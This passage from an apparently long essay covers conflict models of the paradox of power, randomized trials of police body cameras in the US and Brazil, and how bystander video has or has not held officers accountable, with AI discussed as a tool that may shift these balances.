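So far each side's effort has been fixed, but people choose how hard to fight. Jack Hirshleifer allowed for this in a 1991 model and found that poorer sides often gain ground on richer ones, which he called the paradox of power. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer sides have good reason to put relatively more into the struggle.

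*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the model's equations. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which Tullock's formula divides according to how much each side spent on fighting. A poor side that stops producing gives up little, and it fights for a pool that its rival has mostly filled.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve a version in which both sides are equally productive. If the poorer side has 50 units, the richer side has 100, and r is 1, each spends 37.5 units on fighting, which is three quarters of what the poorer side has. Together they produce 75 units with what remains, and each gets 37.5. The poorer side has caught up completely, but it is worse off than if neither had fought and each had kept its own product, which would have left it with 50.

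The two sides end up completely equal only if the poorer side starts with more than r/(2 + r) of the richer side's resources, which is a third when r is 1. If they start with 10 and 100 units, the gap is too large. Solving the model for this case shows the poorer side putting all 10 units into fighting, the richer side spending about 23, and the poorer side taking 30% of the pool. The poorer side still gains a lot, since it started with only 9.1% of the combined resources. Hirshleifer called this narrowing without equality the weak form of the paradox.

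The poorer side gains less when the contest is more decisive. Its share falls to 15% when r is 2 and to about 9%, roughly where it started, when r is 3. When r is above 3, the richer side pulls further ahead. If AI turns a contest into one where the side with slightly better work wins everything, fighting harder may no longer be enough for the poorer side.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that the result also requires both sides to be indifferent to risk and neither side's production to depend on the other's. If either condition fails, the side with more resources also has the better chance of winning. In the model there is also no law, so everything anyone produces can be captured. In a deposit dispute, however hard the tenant fights, they can win back only the deposit, not a share of the landlord's other rents.

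What each side stands to gain also matters. In Hirshleifer's 1989 paper, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and the difference formula decides the outcome. The side that values the prize less spends nothing, and the other takes 93%. A tenant who needs $1,000 for the next deposit may fight hard for it. But a landlord with several thousand flats may have far more than $1,000 at stake, because other tenants may copy a successful claim.

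*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 laboratory experiments that tested the model with 279 people. Participants mostly chose what was best for themselves given the other side's choices, as the model predicts, but those who kept the same partner for many rounds gradually cooperated more. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) describes those experiments as support for the paradox.

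In an experiment by Baik and colleagues, average bids rose and then fell as budgets grew. Groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens under Tullock's formula with r equal to 1. In theory, each student should have bid 40 tokens whatever the budget. They bid an average of 46 tokens with a budget of 90 a round, 70 with a budget of 180, and 46 with a budget of 540. Baik and colleagues think the richest students bid less because winning mattered less to them. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment cannot show how a rich contestant fares against a poor one. It does suggest that a tool that gives everyone more usable effort could make conflicts either more or less intense.

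### Force, control of the tool and the rules

Even when each side chooses its effort, the formula describes only one contest at a time, and a stronger party can often move to another. Skaperdas and Vaidya distinguish the capacity to persuade, which matters in lawsuits and lobbying, from the capacity to inflict violence. AI might make two sides nearly equal in persuasion while their capacities for force remain at 10 against 100. A government that loses in court may ignore the judgment if its police still follow its orders. The threat of force can matter even if no one uses force. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, observes that what a country can achieve by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war.

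The formula also has a fixed multiplier of 5, but in practice the tool's supplier can change it. If the supplier suspends the tenant's account but keeps serving the landlord, the efforts become 10 and 500, and the tenant's chance falls from 9.1% to 2.0%. This risk is greatest for a user whose dispute is with the supplier. An open-weight model removes the risk for anyone with the computing power to run the model.

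The winner of one contest may also change the rules of the next. Suppose ten tenants have reached even odds by pooling, and landlords then persuade the legislature to ban joint claims. Each tenant's chance of winning falls back to 9.1%, with the same AI as before. The lobbying was also a contest in which effort counted, and the landlords could pay for it with money from earlier victories.

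## What did body cameras change in policing?

In Brin's open city, an officer arresting a shoplifter follows procedure because strangers may be watching. Body-worn cameras let researchers test whether real officers also behave better when they may be watched, although the most likely viewer is a supervisor, not a stranger. American police adopted the cameras quickly. By 2016, 47% of the country's general-purpose police agencies had at least some cameras, as did 80% of the largest, according to government figures that Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) cite in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, written for the American Institutes for Research (AIR).

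Researchers tested the effects of body cameras by assigning them to officers or shifts at random. They usually report a result with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the cameras may have made no difference.

### From Rialto to ten trials

The first randomised trial ran for a year in Rialto, California. The police department had only 54 frontline officers, so the researchers randomised nearly 1,000 shifts instead of individual officers. Officers were to record every encounter with the public on camera shifts and go without cameras on the others. They used force about half as often on camera shifts (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016, *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*). Complaints fell by about 90%, but this was measured against the year before the trial, not between shifts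 with and without cameras.

Anything else that changed in Rialto that year, such as its commanders or crime rate, could have contributed to the fall in complaints. The comparison between shifts avoids this problem, but the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras. An officer who learned to calm suspects while wearing a camera might do the same without one, and the trial would then understate the cameras' effect.

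Ariel and colleagues later combined ten trials with the same design, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts in eight police departments. On average across the trials, cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. Assaults on officers were more frequent on shifts with cameras, according to *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016), the main paper on these trials.

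The average hid large differences between sites, with less force at some and more at others, so the team checked how closely each site had followed the protocol. It required officers to turn the camera on as soon as they left their vehicle for any encounter, and to tell people that it was on. Some departments let officers decide instead. The team also found breaches in the camera data, such as a camera shift with no footage, or a camera-free shift with a minute or more of footage.

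| When officers used discretion over recording | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| On camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| On both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

The last row is easy to explain, because those officers used cameras as they liked on every shift, which left little difference to measure. The 71% rise is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers who choose when to record do so once an encounter is already turning violent, and that switching on a camera at that moment may provoke the suspect further. The first idea would explain why recorded encounters are violent, but not why officers used more force on camera shifts overall, since those shifts were assigned at random. The second could explain the overall rise. Differences in reporting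 could too, because the trials relied on officers to log their own use of force, and an officer with footage of an incident may be more careful to report it.

The 37% fall is what advocates of cameras would hope for, but it is based on 160 officers, and two of the three sites had fewer than 25 officers each. The departments that allowed discretion were also not chosen at random. A department that can get its officers to follow a research protocol probably supervises them well in other ways, and cameras may work there because of that supervision.

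Discretion still matters. Ariel and colleagues point out that a camera can deter only if the officer wears it, turns it on and uses it during the encounter, and if the suspect knows about it. An officer with discretion over a body-worn camera therefore controls the evidence of their own conduct, whereas the officer in Brin's allegory cannot switch off the street's cameras.

### Washington's null result

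Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock's *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) describes a trial in Washington, DC, the largest up to that time. The city gave cameras to 1,189 randomly chosen officers and none to 1,035 others, and the researchers followed both groups for at least seven months.

The best estimate is that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance, is 87. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 100 fewer uses of force to about 240 more, including no effect. The estimated changes in complaints (up 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41) and in arrests for disorderly conduct (down 128, with a standard error of 277) are also indistinguishable from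 zero.

Officers in Washington did use their cameras. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without, and on 98% of days in 2016 the department had at least one video for every call that a camera-wearing officer attended. This counts against the view that cameras work if officers use them as instructed. A weaker version of that view could still be true, because the number of videos doesn't show whether officers started recording when they arrived or only after a struggle had begun.

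Yokum and colleagues found that use of force did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived, as it should have if the cameras had restrained everyone. The cameras could have influenced officers who weren't wearing them, because about a third of calls brought together officers from both groups, and a colleague's camera also films the officers nearby.

Yokum and colleagues also considered whether body cameras might add nothing in Washington because officers there were already being filmed. Residents regularly film the police with their phones, and security cameras are common. If that were the explanation, body cameras should matter more at night, when fewer other people are filming. The researchers found no effect at night either, although they had not planned that test in advance and had fewer incidents to work with.

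### Officers who left the camera off

The Washington researchers worked with a cooperative department. In Rio de Janeiro, a local police commander told researchers that body cameras would stop officers "from doing their job". *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, by Magaloni, Melo and Robles, quotes the remark and reports a trial with 470 officers in Rocinha, a favela of around 120,000 people, between December 2015 and November 2016.

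The officers had orders to record their encounters with residents but left about 70% of logged incidents unrecorded. Wearing a camera still changed what they did. When officers had cameras, a shift had 46% lower odds of logging any incident, 37% lower odds of a stop or similar encounter, and 69% lower odds of a response to a request for help in the street.

Some residents probably welcomed fewer stops, since 47% of those surveyed just before the trial agreed that the police were more violent than the criminal groups. Residents had less reason to welcome police ignoring requests for help. Magaloni and colleagues think most officers avoided incidents so they wouldn't have to record them. But the figures come from the units' own logs, so officers may also have dealt with some incidents without logging them.

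Officers were selective about what they did record. Those who reported attacks by residents, who sometimes threw stones or urine at them, recorded more, while those who said they had wounded someone recorded less. Officers who control when their cameras record can collect evidence to defend themselves and avoid creating evidence against themselves.

The local enforcers did little when officers didn't use their cameras. About 80% of officers knew that they could be punished for this, but only 9% had ever received a warning. Magaloni and colleagues then gave cameras to the unit's two supervisors in randomly chosen weeks. In those weeks, the chance that officers logged an incident during a shift rose from 2% to 6% for those without cameras, and from 1% to 3% for those with them. Perhaps the supervisors supervised more when someone could check on them, or officers felt that the supervisor's camera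 was recording them too. Two supervisors are a very small sample, but giving them cameras had a larger effect than any other variation the researchers tried.

### A large fall in Santa Catarina

*Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more encouraging trial from Santa Catarina, one of Brazil's less violent states. For three months in 2018, 150 randomly chosen officers wore cameras and 295 others did not. The researchers compared dispatches, or single incidents that police attended, according to whether at least one officer present belonged to the camera group. Police reported using force in 0.26% of dispatches with such an officer and 0.69% of those without, a rate 61.2% lower. The same figure appears in a December 2023 draft and in the article published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in September 2025.

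Force was rare in both groups. The percentages imply about 60 dispatches with reported force, roughly 20 with a camera and 40 without. The fall in reported force is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few incidents. Arrests and handcuff use fell by only about 6%, which could easily be chance.

As in Rio, the cameras were often off. Officers recorded only 24% of the dispatches that counted as having a camera, partly because many dispatches involved no contact with the public. The fall in the use of force therefore cannot have depended on footage of every incident. Officers, members of the public or both seem to have behaved differently because they might be recorded.

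Barbosa and colleagues have some evidence that officers changed their behavior. They found a fall in the use of force when junior officers wore the cameras, but not when only senior officers did. Members of the public generally would not know an officer's rank, so they had no reason to react differently. Junior officers recorded more often, perhaps because they had careers to protect, and their cameras also filmed senior colleagues. But senior officers were the only ones wearing cameras in about 9% of dispatches, which is too few to rule out chance.

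The effect also appeared mainly in calls that the dispatcher had rated low-risk. A combined measure of force, arrests and charges of resisting the police fell by 51% in those calls and by a statistically insignificant 9% in high-risk ones. Similarly, cameras in Rio reduced the activity of ordinary patrols but not of the tactical units that get into gunfights. Both comparisons are imprecise, but they suggest that a camera can keep an argument over loud music from turning into a fight and may do little once people have drawn weapons.

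Cameras also changed what officers wrote down. Reports of domestic violence rose by 69%, from a low base of 1.6% of dispatches, and officers' reports were more likely to mention a victim. This may matter as much to the weaker party as the fall in police use of force, since an incident that officers never report is unlikely to reach an investigator or a court. It also benefits people whose conflict is with someone other than the police.

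On randomly chosen days, the researchers withdrew all the cameras. The difference in force disappeared on those days, although some of the improvement in reports remained. So officers do not seem to have learned lasting restraint from the cameras, and a department that wants less force would have to keep using them.

### Why the trials disagree

Barbosa and colleagues think that earlier trials missed real effects because they compared officers or shifts. If an officer without a camera spends half the week beside a colleague who has one, the comparison group is partly exposed to cameras too. When they reanalysed their own data by comparing officers, the estimated fall in use of force shrank from 61% to 26.5%. When they compared shifts, it shrank to about 16% and was no longer statistically significant.

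Mixing the groups shrinks an effect towards zero, which could explain some of the weak results elsewhere. It does not explain the result in Washington, because some fall should still have been visible when the whole city got cameras, and there was none. A more likely reason is that the places differ. Barbosa and colleagues found larger effects in neighbourhoods where police had used more force before the trial, and police violence is a much bigger problem in Brazil than in the United States. But Rio is more violent than Santa Catarina, and officers in Rio refused to record. Cameras may do the most good where officers use too much force and commanders want them to use less, and perhaps few police departments meet both conditions.

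Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) pooled many trials in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* and found no clear or consistent effect on most police or citizen behavior, including the use of force. Complaints can fall, but the researchers could not tell whether officers were treating people better or people were less likely to complain about the same treatment. Someone who knows that the department has a video may drop a false complaint, or may drop a true one for fear of how the department will interpret the video.

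In the more recent AIR review, Jefferys and colleagues average the effects of all kinds of police reform in the United States, including de-escalation training, limits on Tasers and federal oversight. They estimate that use of force was 11% lower after reform (interval from 25% lower to 5% higher) and complaints were 18% lower (interval from 39% lower to 12% higher). Only 10 of the 18 studies concern cameras, so these figures are not estimates of the effect of cameras.

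One comparison in the review does concern cameras alone. In two trials with volunteer officers, force and complaints together fell by 31%, with an interval from 8% to 48%. In one of these trials, in Orlando, 46 of 89 officers were chosen at random to get cameras. Chance decided which volunteers wore cameras, so the fall is not simply a result of better officers choosing them. But volunteers may be more willing than other officers to switch cameras on and change their behaviour, and the officers whom the public most needs to restrain are probably not the first to volunteer. In mandatory programmes, the average fall was only 8%, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the volunteer and mandatory results.

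### Who controls the footage?

Most of these results concern officers' behaviour at the scene. They provide much less evidence on whether footage of misconduct reaches an enforcer, or what the enforcer then does. Lum and colleagues concluded in 2020 that research had not addressed whether cameras make police more accountable.

Washington's trial offers a little evidence on whether footage settles disputes between an officer's word and a citizen's. Yokum and colleagues recorded whether investigators upheld each complaint, rejected it or left it unresolved for lack of facts. If footage were settling disputes, fewer complaints should have been left unresolved, but the researchers detected no such change. They also detected no change in whether prosecutors pursued the charges on which police had arrested people. Few complaints lead to a finding against an officer, so the trial could have missed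 a modest effect. The researchers had only the police department's copy of the court data, so they couldn't follow a case if prosecutors changed the charges.

Outsiders often cannot see the recordings. In Santa Catarina, police supervisors reviewed videos and used them in training, but strict rules limited anyone else's access, and few recordings reached the public. Even the researchers who ran the trial never saw one. Barbosa and colleagues therefore describe the cameras as a way for police to monitor themselves, which does not necessarily increase outside scrutiny.

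A case in Rocinha, before Rio's trial of body cameras, shows how much can depend on who owns a camera. In 2013 a bricklayer, Amarildo de Souza, disappeared after police took him to one of their buildings. Security footage showed him going in. The police unit's commander said he had left by another door, where the camera was broken. A recording from a neighbour's window could have tested that story, but only the police had cameras on the building. The scandal over de Souza's torture and death badly damaged the unit's reputation.

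Footage can still be useful once it reaches a court. In 2024 the public defender's office in Santa Catarina, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, looked at 90 court cases involving police officers and found that 76% of the decisions used body-camera footage as evidence. We can't tell from this figure which side the footage helped, or how many cases never reached court because there was no footage. Footage is often incomplete or missing in some of the most serious cases. A police operation in the state of São Paulo killed 56 people in early 2024. By March prosecutors had examined 31 alleged shoot-outs in which people died, and only six had complete footage, according to IHU (2025), a Brazilian university institute. Footage can be missing because officers had no cameras or because somebody failed to record.

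### The power to change the system

São Paulo's body cameras gave police little discretion over recording. The programme began in 2020 and grew to 10,125 cameras that recorded without interruption, according to the Supreme Federal Court's ruling of December 2024, *SL 1696*. Public defenders sued the state over cameras in 2023. The state later planned to switch to cameras that someone must activate, remotely or by hand, which it said would be cheaper. Congresso em Foco's *Câmeras corporais da PM de SP devem gravar de forma ininterrupta* reports that the court's president, Luís Roberto Barroso, ordered São Paulo to keep continuous recording.

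By August 2026 the state had 15,000 new cameras, and more than 93% of recordings were activated remotely, according to Nogueira (2026), in *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais*. Remote activation takes the decision to record away from the officer on the street, a change that the results of the ten trials seem to support. But someone else in the police may still make that decision, and a commander who doesn't want a record of an operation might be as reluctant to start one as the officers are.

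Santa Catarina's military police stopped using body cameras altogether at the end of 2024, citing technical problems, about nine months before the trial's results appeared in a journal. Barbosa and colleagues had estimated that the cameras' benefits were worth about nine times their net public cost, mainly because they prevented violence. The public defenders sued in 2025 to bring the cameras back, and a court ordered the state to produce studies on their use.

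In March 2026 a state legislator, Marquito, introduced a bill to restore the cameras, arguing that the old programme had no stable basis in law. The bill would limit recordings to official uses, including evidence and outside oversight of the police. But it would make the programme depend on available money, and it would let the state's executive, which also runs the police, write the rules on who may see the recordings. Supporters would therefore still have to win the argument over access if the bill passed.

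In both states, the police or their government could change or end the system, but a person mistreated by an officer could not. The opposition came from organizations with lawyers and standing to sue. A resident with a very good AI model might have written the same legal arguments as the public defenders, but would have found it harder to get a court to order a whole state to change its policy.

### When AI searches the footage

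Police departments have far more footage than anyone could watch. At Washington's rate of 665 videos a year per officer, each about 11 minutes long, the 1,189 officers with cameras in the trial would produce about 145,000 hours of video a year. Watching it all would take more than seventy people working full-time. Without software, supervisors can review only a small sample or the few incidents that draw complaints, and an officer can reasonably expect that nobody will watch the footage of most encounters.

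Jefferys and colleagues mention two AI products, Truleo and Truststat, that process body-camera recordings automatically. They hope such tools will let researchers measure how officers speak to people in every encounter, instead of relying on complaints and officers' own reports of force. They also say researchers are only beginning to understand how the tools might affect police reform.

Software that examined the recordings could greatly improve accountability. Many of the trials in this section relied on officers to report their own use of force, and the software could find incidents nobody had logged. It could also show that a particular officer always switches the camera on late. But it cannot analyse an encounter the officer didn't record, so automatic review would make officers' discretion over recording more important.

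If a police department and a defence lawyer had the same AI model, the department could do more with it because it has more recordings. The lawyer may get the recording of one client's arrest and can use the model to search it for anything that contradicts the officer's account. The department can run the model over every arrest the officer has recorded. Only the department can find out whether the officer makes a habit of what the client alleges, though it may not want to know. It could also use the model to search the recordings for evidence against the people in them.

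The resource that matters here is data, and a better model may widen the gap between the police department and the defence lawyer. The department's 145,000 hours of video gave it little advantage while nobody could watch them all, but the archive becomes valuable to whoever holds it once a machine can. A court could narrow the gap by ordering the department to hand over an officer's past recordings or run a search the defence specifies, though the court would have to protect the privacy of everyone else in the videos.

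### What a camera trial can say about equal access

With symmetric access, both the officer and the person stopped could record the encounter and use their recordings. These trials gave cameras only to the police, who were already the stronger party and who kept the recordings. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of an employer watching its staff, not of the public watching the police, which is the subject of Brin's argument.

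An officer may fear a supervisor watching the footage more than a stranger, because the supervisor can affect promotion and pay. But a supervisor may also want to protect the unit, as those in Rocinha apparently did, while a stranger has no such reason to ignore misconduct. So even where police-held cameras fail to reduce force, cameras held by other people might still reduce it.

Bystanders' phones further complicate the comparison, because anyone nearby could film the officers without body-worn cameras. The trials therefore measured what a police camera adds to whatever effect the public's cameras already had. Washington's null result is equally consistent with phones having already made officers more careful and with officers ignoring cameras of every kind. The test at night counts slightly against the first explanation, but a trial would have to vary the public's ability to film to separate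 the two.

A closer test of symmetric access would change who gets the recording. A department could give every officer a camera and automatically send the video from a random half of stops to the person stopped, with a simple way to pass it to an independent investigator. If officers knew in advance which stops would be shared, researchers could test whether sharing changed how much force they used. If officers did not know, researchers could instead test whether having the footage helped people get their complaints upheld. Such a trial would need the consent of the department, which holds the cameras, the recordings and most of the data on the results.

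## When has video filmed by the public held officials to account?

Video filmed by the public comes closer to the mutual watching that Brin hoped for than body-worn cameras do, because the people who film keep the recordings. In the best-known American cases, a recording undermined the official account, sometimes within hours, but some of the officers involved have never been charged with a crime.

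Erik Crespo, the teenager in Schneier's essay, secretly made an audio recording of his own interrogation. Bystanders, including Renee Good's partner, filmed the events in the other cases.

| Case | What the recording showed | What officials said | Consequence for officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney King, Los Angeles, 1991 | Officers hitting King with batons more than 50 times | Police reports played down the force and the injuries | State jury convicted nobody; federal jury convicted two |
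| Erik Crespo, New York, 2005 | A detective questioning Crespo for over an hour | The detective testified that no interrogation took place | Perjury conviction |
| Eric Garner, New York, 2014 | An officer's arm around Garner's neck as he says he can't breathe | An internal police report left out the neck hold | No criminal charge; dismissal after five years |
| Walter Scott, South Carolina, 2015 | An officer shooting Scott as he runs away | The officer said he had feared for his life | State jury deadlocked; federal guilty plea and 20 years in prison |
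| George Floyd, Minneapolis, 2020 | An officer kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes | Police announced a "medical incident" | Murder conviction and 22.5 years in prison; three colleagues also convicted |
| Renee Good, Minneapolis, January 2026 | An officer firing at Good as her car starts to move | Self-defence against a driver using her car as a weapon | No criminal charge by late October 2026 |
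| Alex Pretti, Minneapolis, January 2026 | Officers shooting Pretti, who had been holding only a phone | A "domestic terrorist" had violently resisted | No criminal charge by late October 2026 |

### Contradicting the official account

George Holliday filmed from his balcony as Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King. King's brother tried unsuccessfully to complain at a police station, and Holliday took his tape to a television station. The Christopher Commission, which the mayor set up to examine the police department, concluded that without the tape the department might well have rejected a complaint for lack of proof.

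In two later cases, it helped that the officer didn't know about the recording. Michael Slager, who shot Walter Scott, said that Scott had taken his Taser. Feidin Santana, a passer-by who had filmed the shooting, learned of this account and gave his video to Scott's family. Prosecutors charged Slager with murder three days after the shooting. Crespo's lawyer waited until the detective had denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place, then produced the recording.

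An officer who knows about a recording can give an account that fits it. As filming becomes routine, public video will probably expose fewer outright lies, though it may also deter some officers from misconduct.

The video of Good's death is harder to interpret than the video of Scott's. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026), Good began to pull forward after masked immigration officers ordered her out of her car. An officer in front of the car fired at the windshield, then twice more while about an arm's length from the open driver's window. The Department of Homeland Security says that Good "weaponized her vehicle". Her family says in a lawsuit that she was driving away from the officer, according to Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ICE agent in Renée Good killing* (2026). Viewers who accept everything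 the video shows can still disagree about whether the first shot was lawful, or think that it was lawful and the next two were not.

Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, was carrying a gun when officers confronted him 17 days later, but they took it from him before he was shot. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, called him a domestic terrorist. Biesecker and Vancleave (2026) report in *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* that bystanders' videos show only a phone in his hand. No footage has emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking the officers just before his death.

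### When prosecutors and jurors have the video

American courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, so jurors have to decide what the officer could reasonably have feared. At the first trial over King's beating, in 1992, the defence played the tape in slow motion while a police expert described the blows as the officers' responses to King's movements. The jury acquitted the four officers on every charge but one, on which it could not agree.

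People also see different things in the same footage. In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (Yale Law Journal, 2016), Roseanna Sommers found that mock jurors' existing attitudes to the police affected what they saw in videos of police encounters. Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman found a similar split in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), for which they showed 1,350 Americans a police video of a car chase. The Supreme Court had said that no reasonable juror could interpret the video in the fleeing driver's favour. Most viewers agreed with the court, but a substantial minority did not, and liberals and Black viewers were more likely to disagree. A criminal conviction requires a unanimous jury, so a few jurors who see the video differently can block it.

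The Floyd video, filmed by a 17-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, left less room for this kind of disagreement. Derek Chauvin knelt on Floyd for about nine minutes while bystanders pleaded with him to stop, which made it hard to argue that he had acted in a split second. The video quickly discredited the police department's first statement, but the jury heard weeks of other evidence before it convicted Chauvin. Prosecutors also had police body-camera footage, medical evidence and the testimony of Chauvin's own police chief.

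King's and Scott's cases ended in convictions only because federal prosecutors could bring their own charges. After a state jury failed to convict anyone for beating King, federal prosecutors charged the same officers with violating his civil rights, and a jury convicted two of them. Slager pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence after a state jury deadlocked over Scott's death.

In Garner's case, a local grand jury declined to indict the officer, Daniel Pantaleo, in 2014. Federal prosecutors also declined to charge him, deciding in 2019 that they could not prove he had acted wilfully, as federal civil rights law requires. The police department then dismissed him for using a hold that its rules prohibited.

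Settlements were easier to obtain than convictions. New York paid Garner's family $5.9 million, and Minneapolis paid Floyd's family $27 million. Such payments usually come from public funds rather than from the officers, so they put more pressure on the city than on the officer who was filmed.

### When the federal government is the other side

Floyd, Good and Pretti all died in Minneapolis while Keith Ellison was Minnesota's attorney general. Chauvin worked for the city, which dismissed him the day after Floyd's death, and the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA) could investigate him. The officers who shot Good and Pretti worked for federal immigration agencies, so the federal government is both the second enforcer and the officers' employer.

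The BCA lost access to federal evidence on the day Good died. The FBI had planned to share it but changed its mind, according to MPR News' *Feds turn over evidence in ICE shootings* (2026). After Pretti's death, federal agents physically blocked BCA investigators from the scene. That night a federal judge ordered the agencies not to destroy or alter evidence, The Advocate reported. The Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation into Pretti's death but said Good's did not warrant one, according to Audacy.

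In a lawsuit filed in March, Minnesota alleged that a Justice Department lawyer had flown to the state in February and asked for its evidence about Pretti while refusing to share any in return (KAXE, 2026). On 13 July, more than six months after Good's death, Hennepin County's chief prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, announced that federal authorities had handed over body-camera footage, statements and Good's car.

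The transfers soon stopped again. On 10 September the US Attorney's Office told Moriarty that they were on hold indefinitely "in light of challenges with D.C.", according to court filings that the Associated Press reported in October. Minnesota has again asked a judge to order the agencies to share their evidence. The Justice Department argues that it can refuse, and that its rules on such requests apply only once a formal legal case is under way. If the court accepts that argument, state prosecutors may have to charge an officer before they can demand the evidence they want to use in deciding whether to charge.

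Public video helped the state investigate without federal cooperation. Moriarty's office set up websites where people could submit evidence, as The Spokesman-Review reported, and by July the state had more than 1,000 pieces of evidence on the federal shootings. But investigators still lack the phones of the officers who fired and recordings of key interviews. In Pretti's case they also lack the officers' guns, the bullets and casings, and one officer's recorded statement. Investigators can test an officer's claim of self-defence against his first statement and the physical evidence, but they cannot get either from a bystander's phone.

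In late October 2026 Pretti's parents, Michael and Susan, said the government was shielding the officers and had given them no substantive information for nine months. "The federal government went on TV and lied about Alex," Susan Pretti said. They met Minnesota's US attorney, Dan Rosen, in July, but he would not give them even basic information about the federal investigation. The parents also accused the Justice Department of violating a federal victims' rights law, according to *Alex Pretti's family say they have no answers* (Edwards and Wild, 2026).

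No prosecutor had charged anyone over either death by 23 October, and Newsweek's 4 December article on the Good family's lawsuit reports no charges since. Moriarty says her office has the authority to charge federal officers, while the Trump administration has suggested that state prosecutors lack jurisdiction. The Star Tribune's *Does Mary Moriarty have a path to prosecute ICE agent?* explains that any case she brings could be tried in federal court. She leaves office on 4 January 2027, so the decision may pass to her successor.

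Good's family can also sue in civil court without a prosecutor's consent. On 1 October they sued Jonathan Ross, the Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer who shot her, and six current or former officials. They generally have until 30 December to deliver the court papers to the defendants, though a judge can allow more time. The Supreme Court has steadily narrowed the grounds on which people can sue individual federal officers for violating their constitutional rights, which is a larger obstacle than the deadline.

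Another shooting during the same immigration operation did lead to charges against the officer. An ICE officer shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the leg, and federal prosecutors first accused Sosa-Celis of attacking him. They dropped the case after video evidence cast doubt on the officer's story. Minnesota then charged the officer, Christian Castro, with assault and falsely reporting a crime. Castro was in custody in Texas, but the governor there declined to sign an extradition warrant right away, and Castro was released. Federal prosecutors then charged him with lying to investigators (Durkin Richer, *AP Source*, 2026). They allege in the indictment that nobody hit Castro with a broom, though he had claimed someone did, and that he fired through a closing front door (Gonzalez and Durkin Richer, *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting*, 2026). Castro denies the charge.

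Like the charge against Crespo's detective, the federal charge concerns what an officer said, not how he treated a suspect. A recording is often better at proving a lie than mistreatment, since a jury can compare the officer's words with the recording without deciding what he feared. Enforcers may also find it easier to punish an officer who deceived them. ProPublica reported that Justice Department officials had blocked a more serious civil rights charge against Castro over the shooting itself.

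### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Four of the seven cases in the table ended with at least one officer convicted. This share is not a reliable estimate of how often public video leads to a conviction, because these cases are famous partly for what happened after the filming. A recording that its owner never posts, or that a prosecutor watches and sets aside, rarely makes the news. Some failures do become famous, such as the 1992 acquittals in King's case, which set off riots that killed more than 50 people.

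Even a killing by a federal agent can remain little known. Newsweek found that a federal immigration agent had shot dead Ruben Ray Martinez, a 23-year-old American, in Texas in March 2025, ten months before Good's death. The government had not publicly disclosed its role.

Philip Stinson, a criminologist at Bowling Green State University, has tracked prosecutions of police officers since 2005. By April 2021 he had counted about 140 state and local officers charged with murder or manslaughter over an on-duty shooting. Courts had convicted 44 of them, seven of murder, and some cases were still pending. Police in the United States fatally shoot roughly 1,000 people a year, so prosecutors brought such charges in about 1% of fatal shootings.

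That isn't a failure rate either, because many of the shootings were lawful. The figures also leave out federal officers and deaths that didn't involve a shooting, such as Garner's and Floyd's, and they don't separate cases with public video from cases without it. Researchers could measure what video adds by comparing the outcomes of every excessive-force complaint in a city over several years, with and without a bystander's recording. But people may be more likely to film long or violent encounters, which might have led to punishment even without the video.

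### The right to film

Most of the regional federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who openly film police doing their job in public. An early example was *Glik v. Cunniffe* in 2011, in which Boston police had arrested a man for filming an arrest in a park. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the question.

The right to film police does not allow people to obstruct officers or enter places closed to the public. Arizona banned filming within eight feet of police activity in 2022, but a federal court struck the law down. Florida now lets officers order people who are interfering or harassing to stay 25 feet away, which may be too far for a phone to record what anyone says. Secret recording is legally riskier because some states require everyone in a conversation to consent. Crespo's recording was lawful because New York lets one participant record without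 telling the others.

An officer who violates the right to film police may not have to pay damages, because qualified immunity protects officials unless earlier law had clearly established the right. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied this doctrine to Denver officers accused of seizing a man's tablet to look for a video of an arrest. The court held that the right had not been clearly established in 2014, even though the officers had been taught in training that it existed.

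The right can also be hard to enforce in time. In January 2026, between the deaths of Good and Pretti, a federal judge in Minnesota ordered immigration officers not to retaliate against peaceful protesters and observers. An appeals court suspended the order within days. In July 2025, Noem had said that violence against officers included videotaping them.

### Using AI to name masked officers

Many immigration officers now wear masks, so a video may show what an officer did without showing who did it. An unidentified officer is hard to discipline or sue. In August 2025 Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands who runs the website ICE List, told Politico that volunteers had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked officers.

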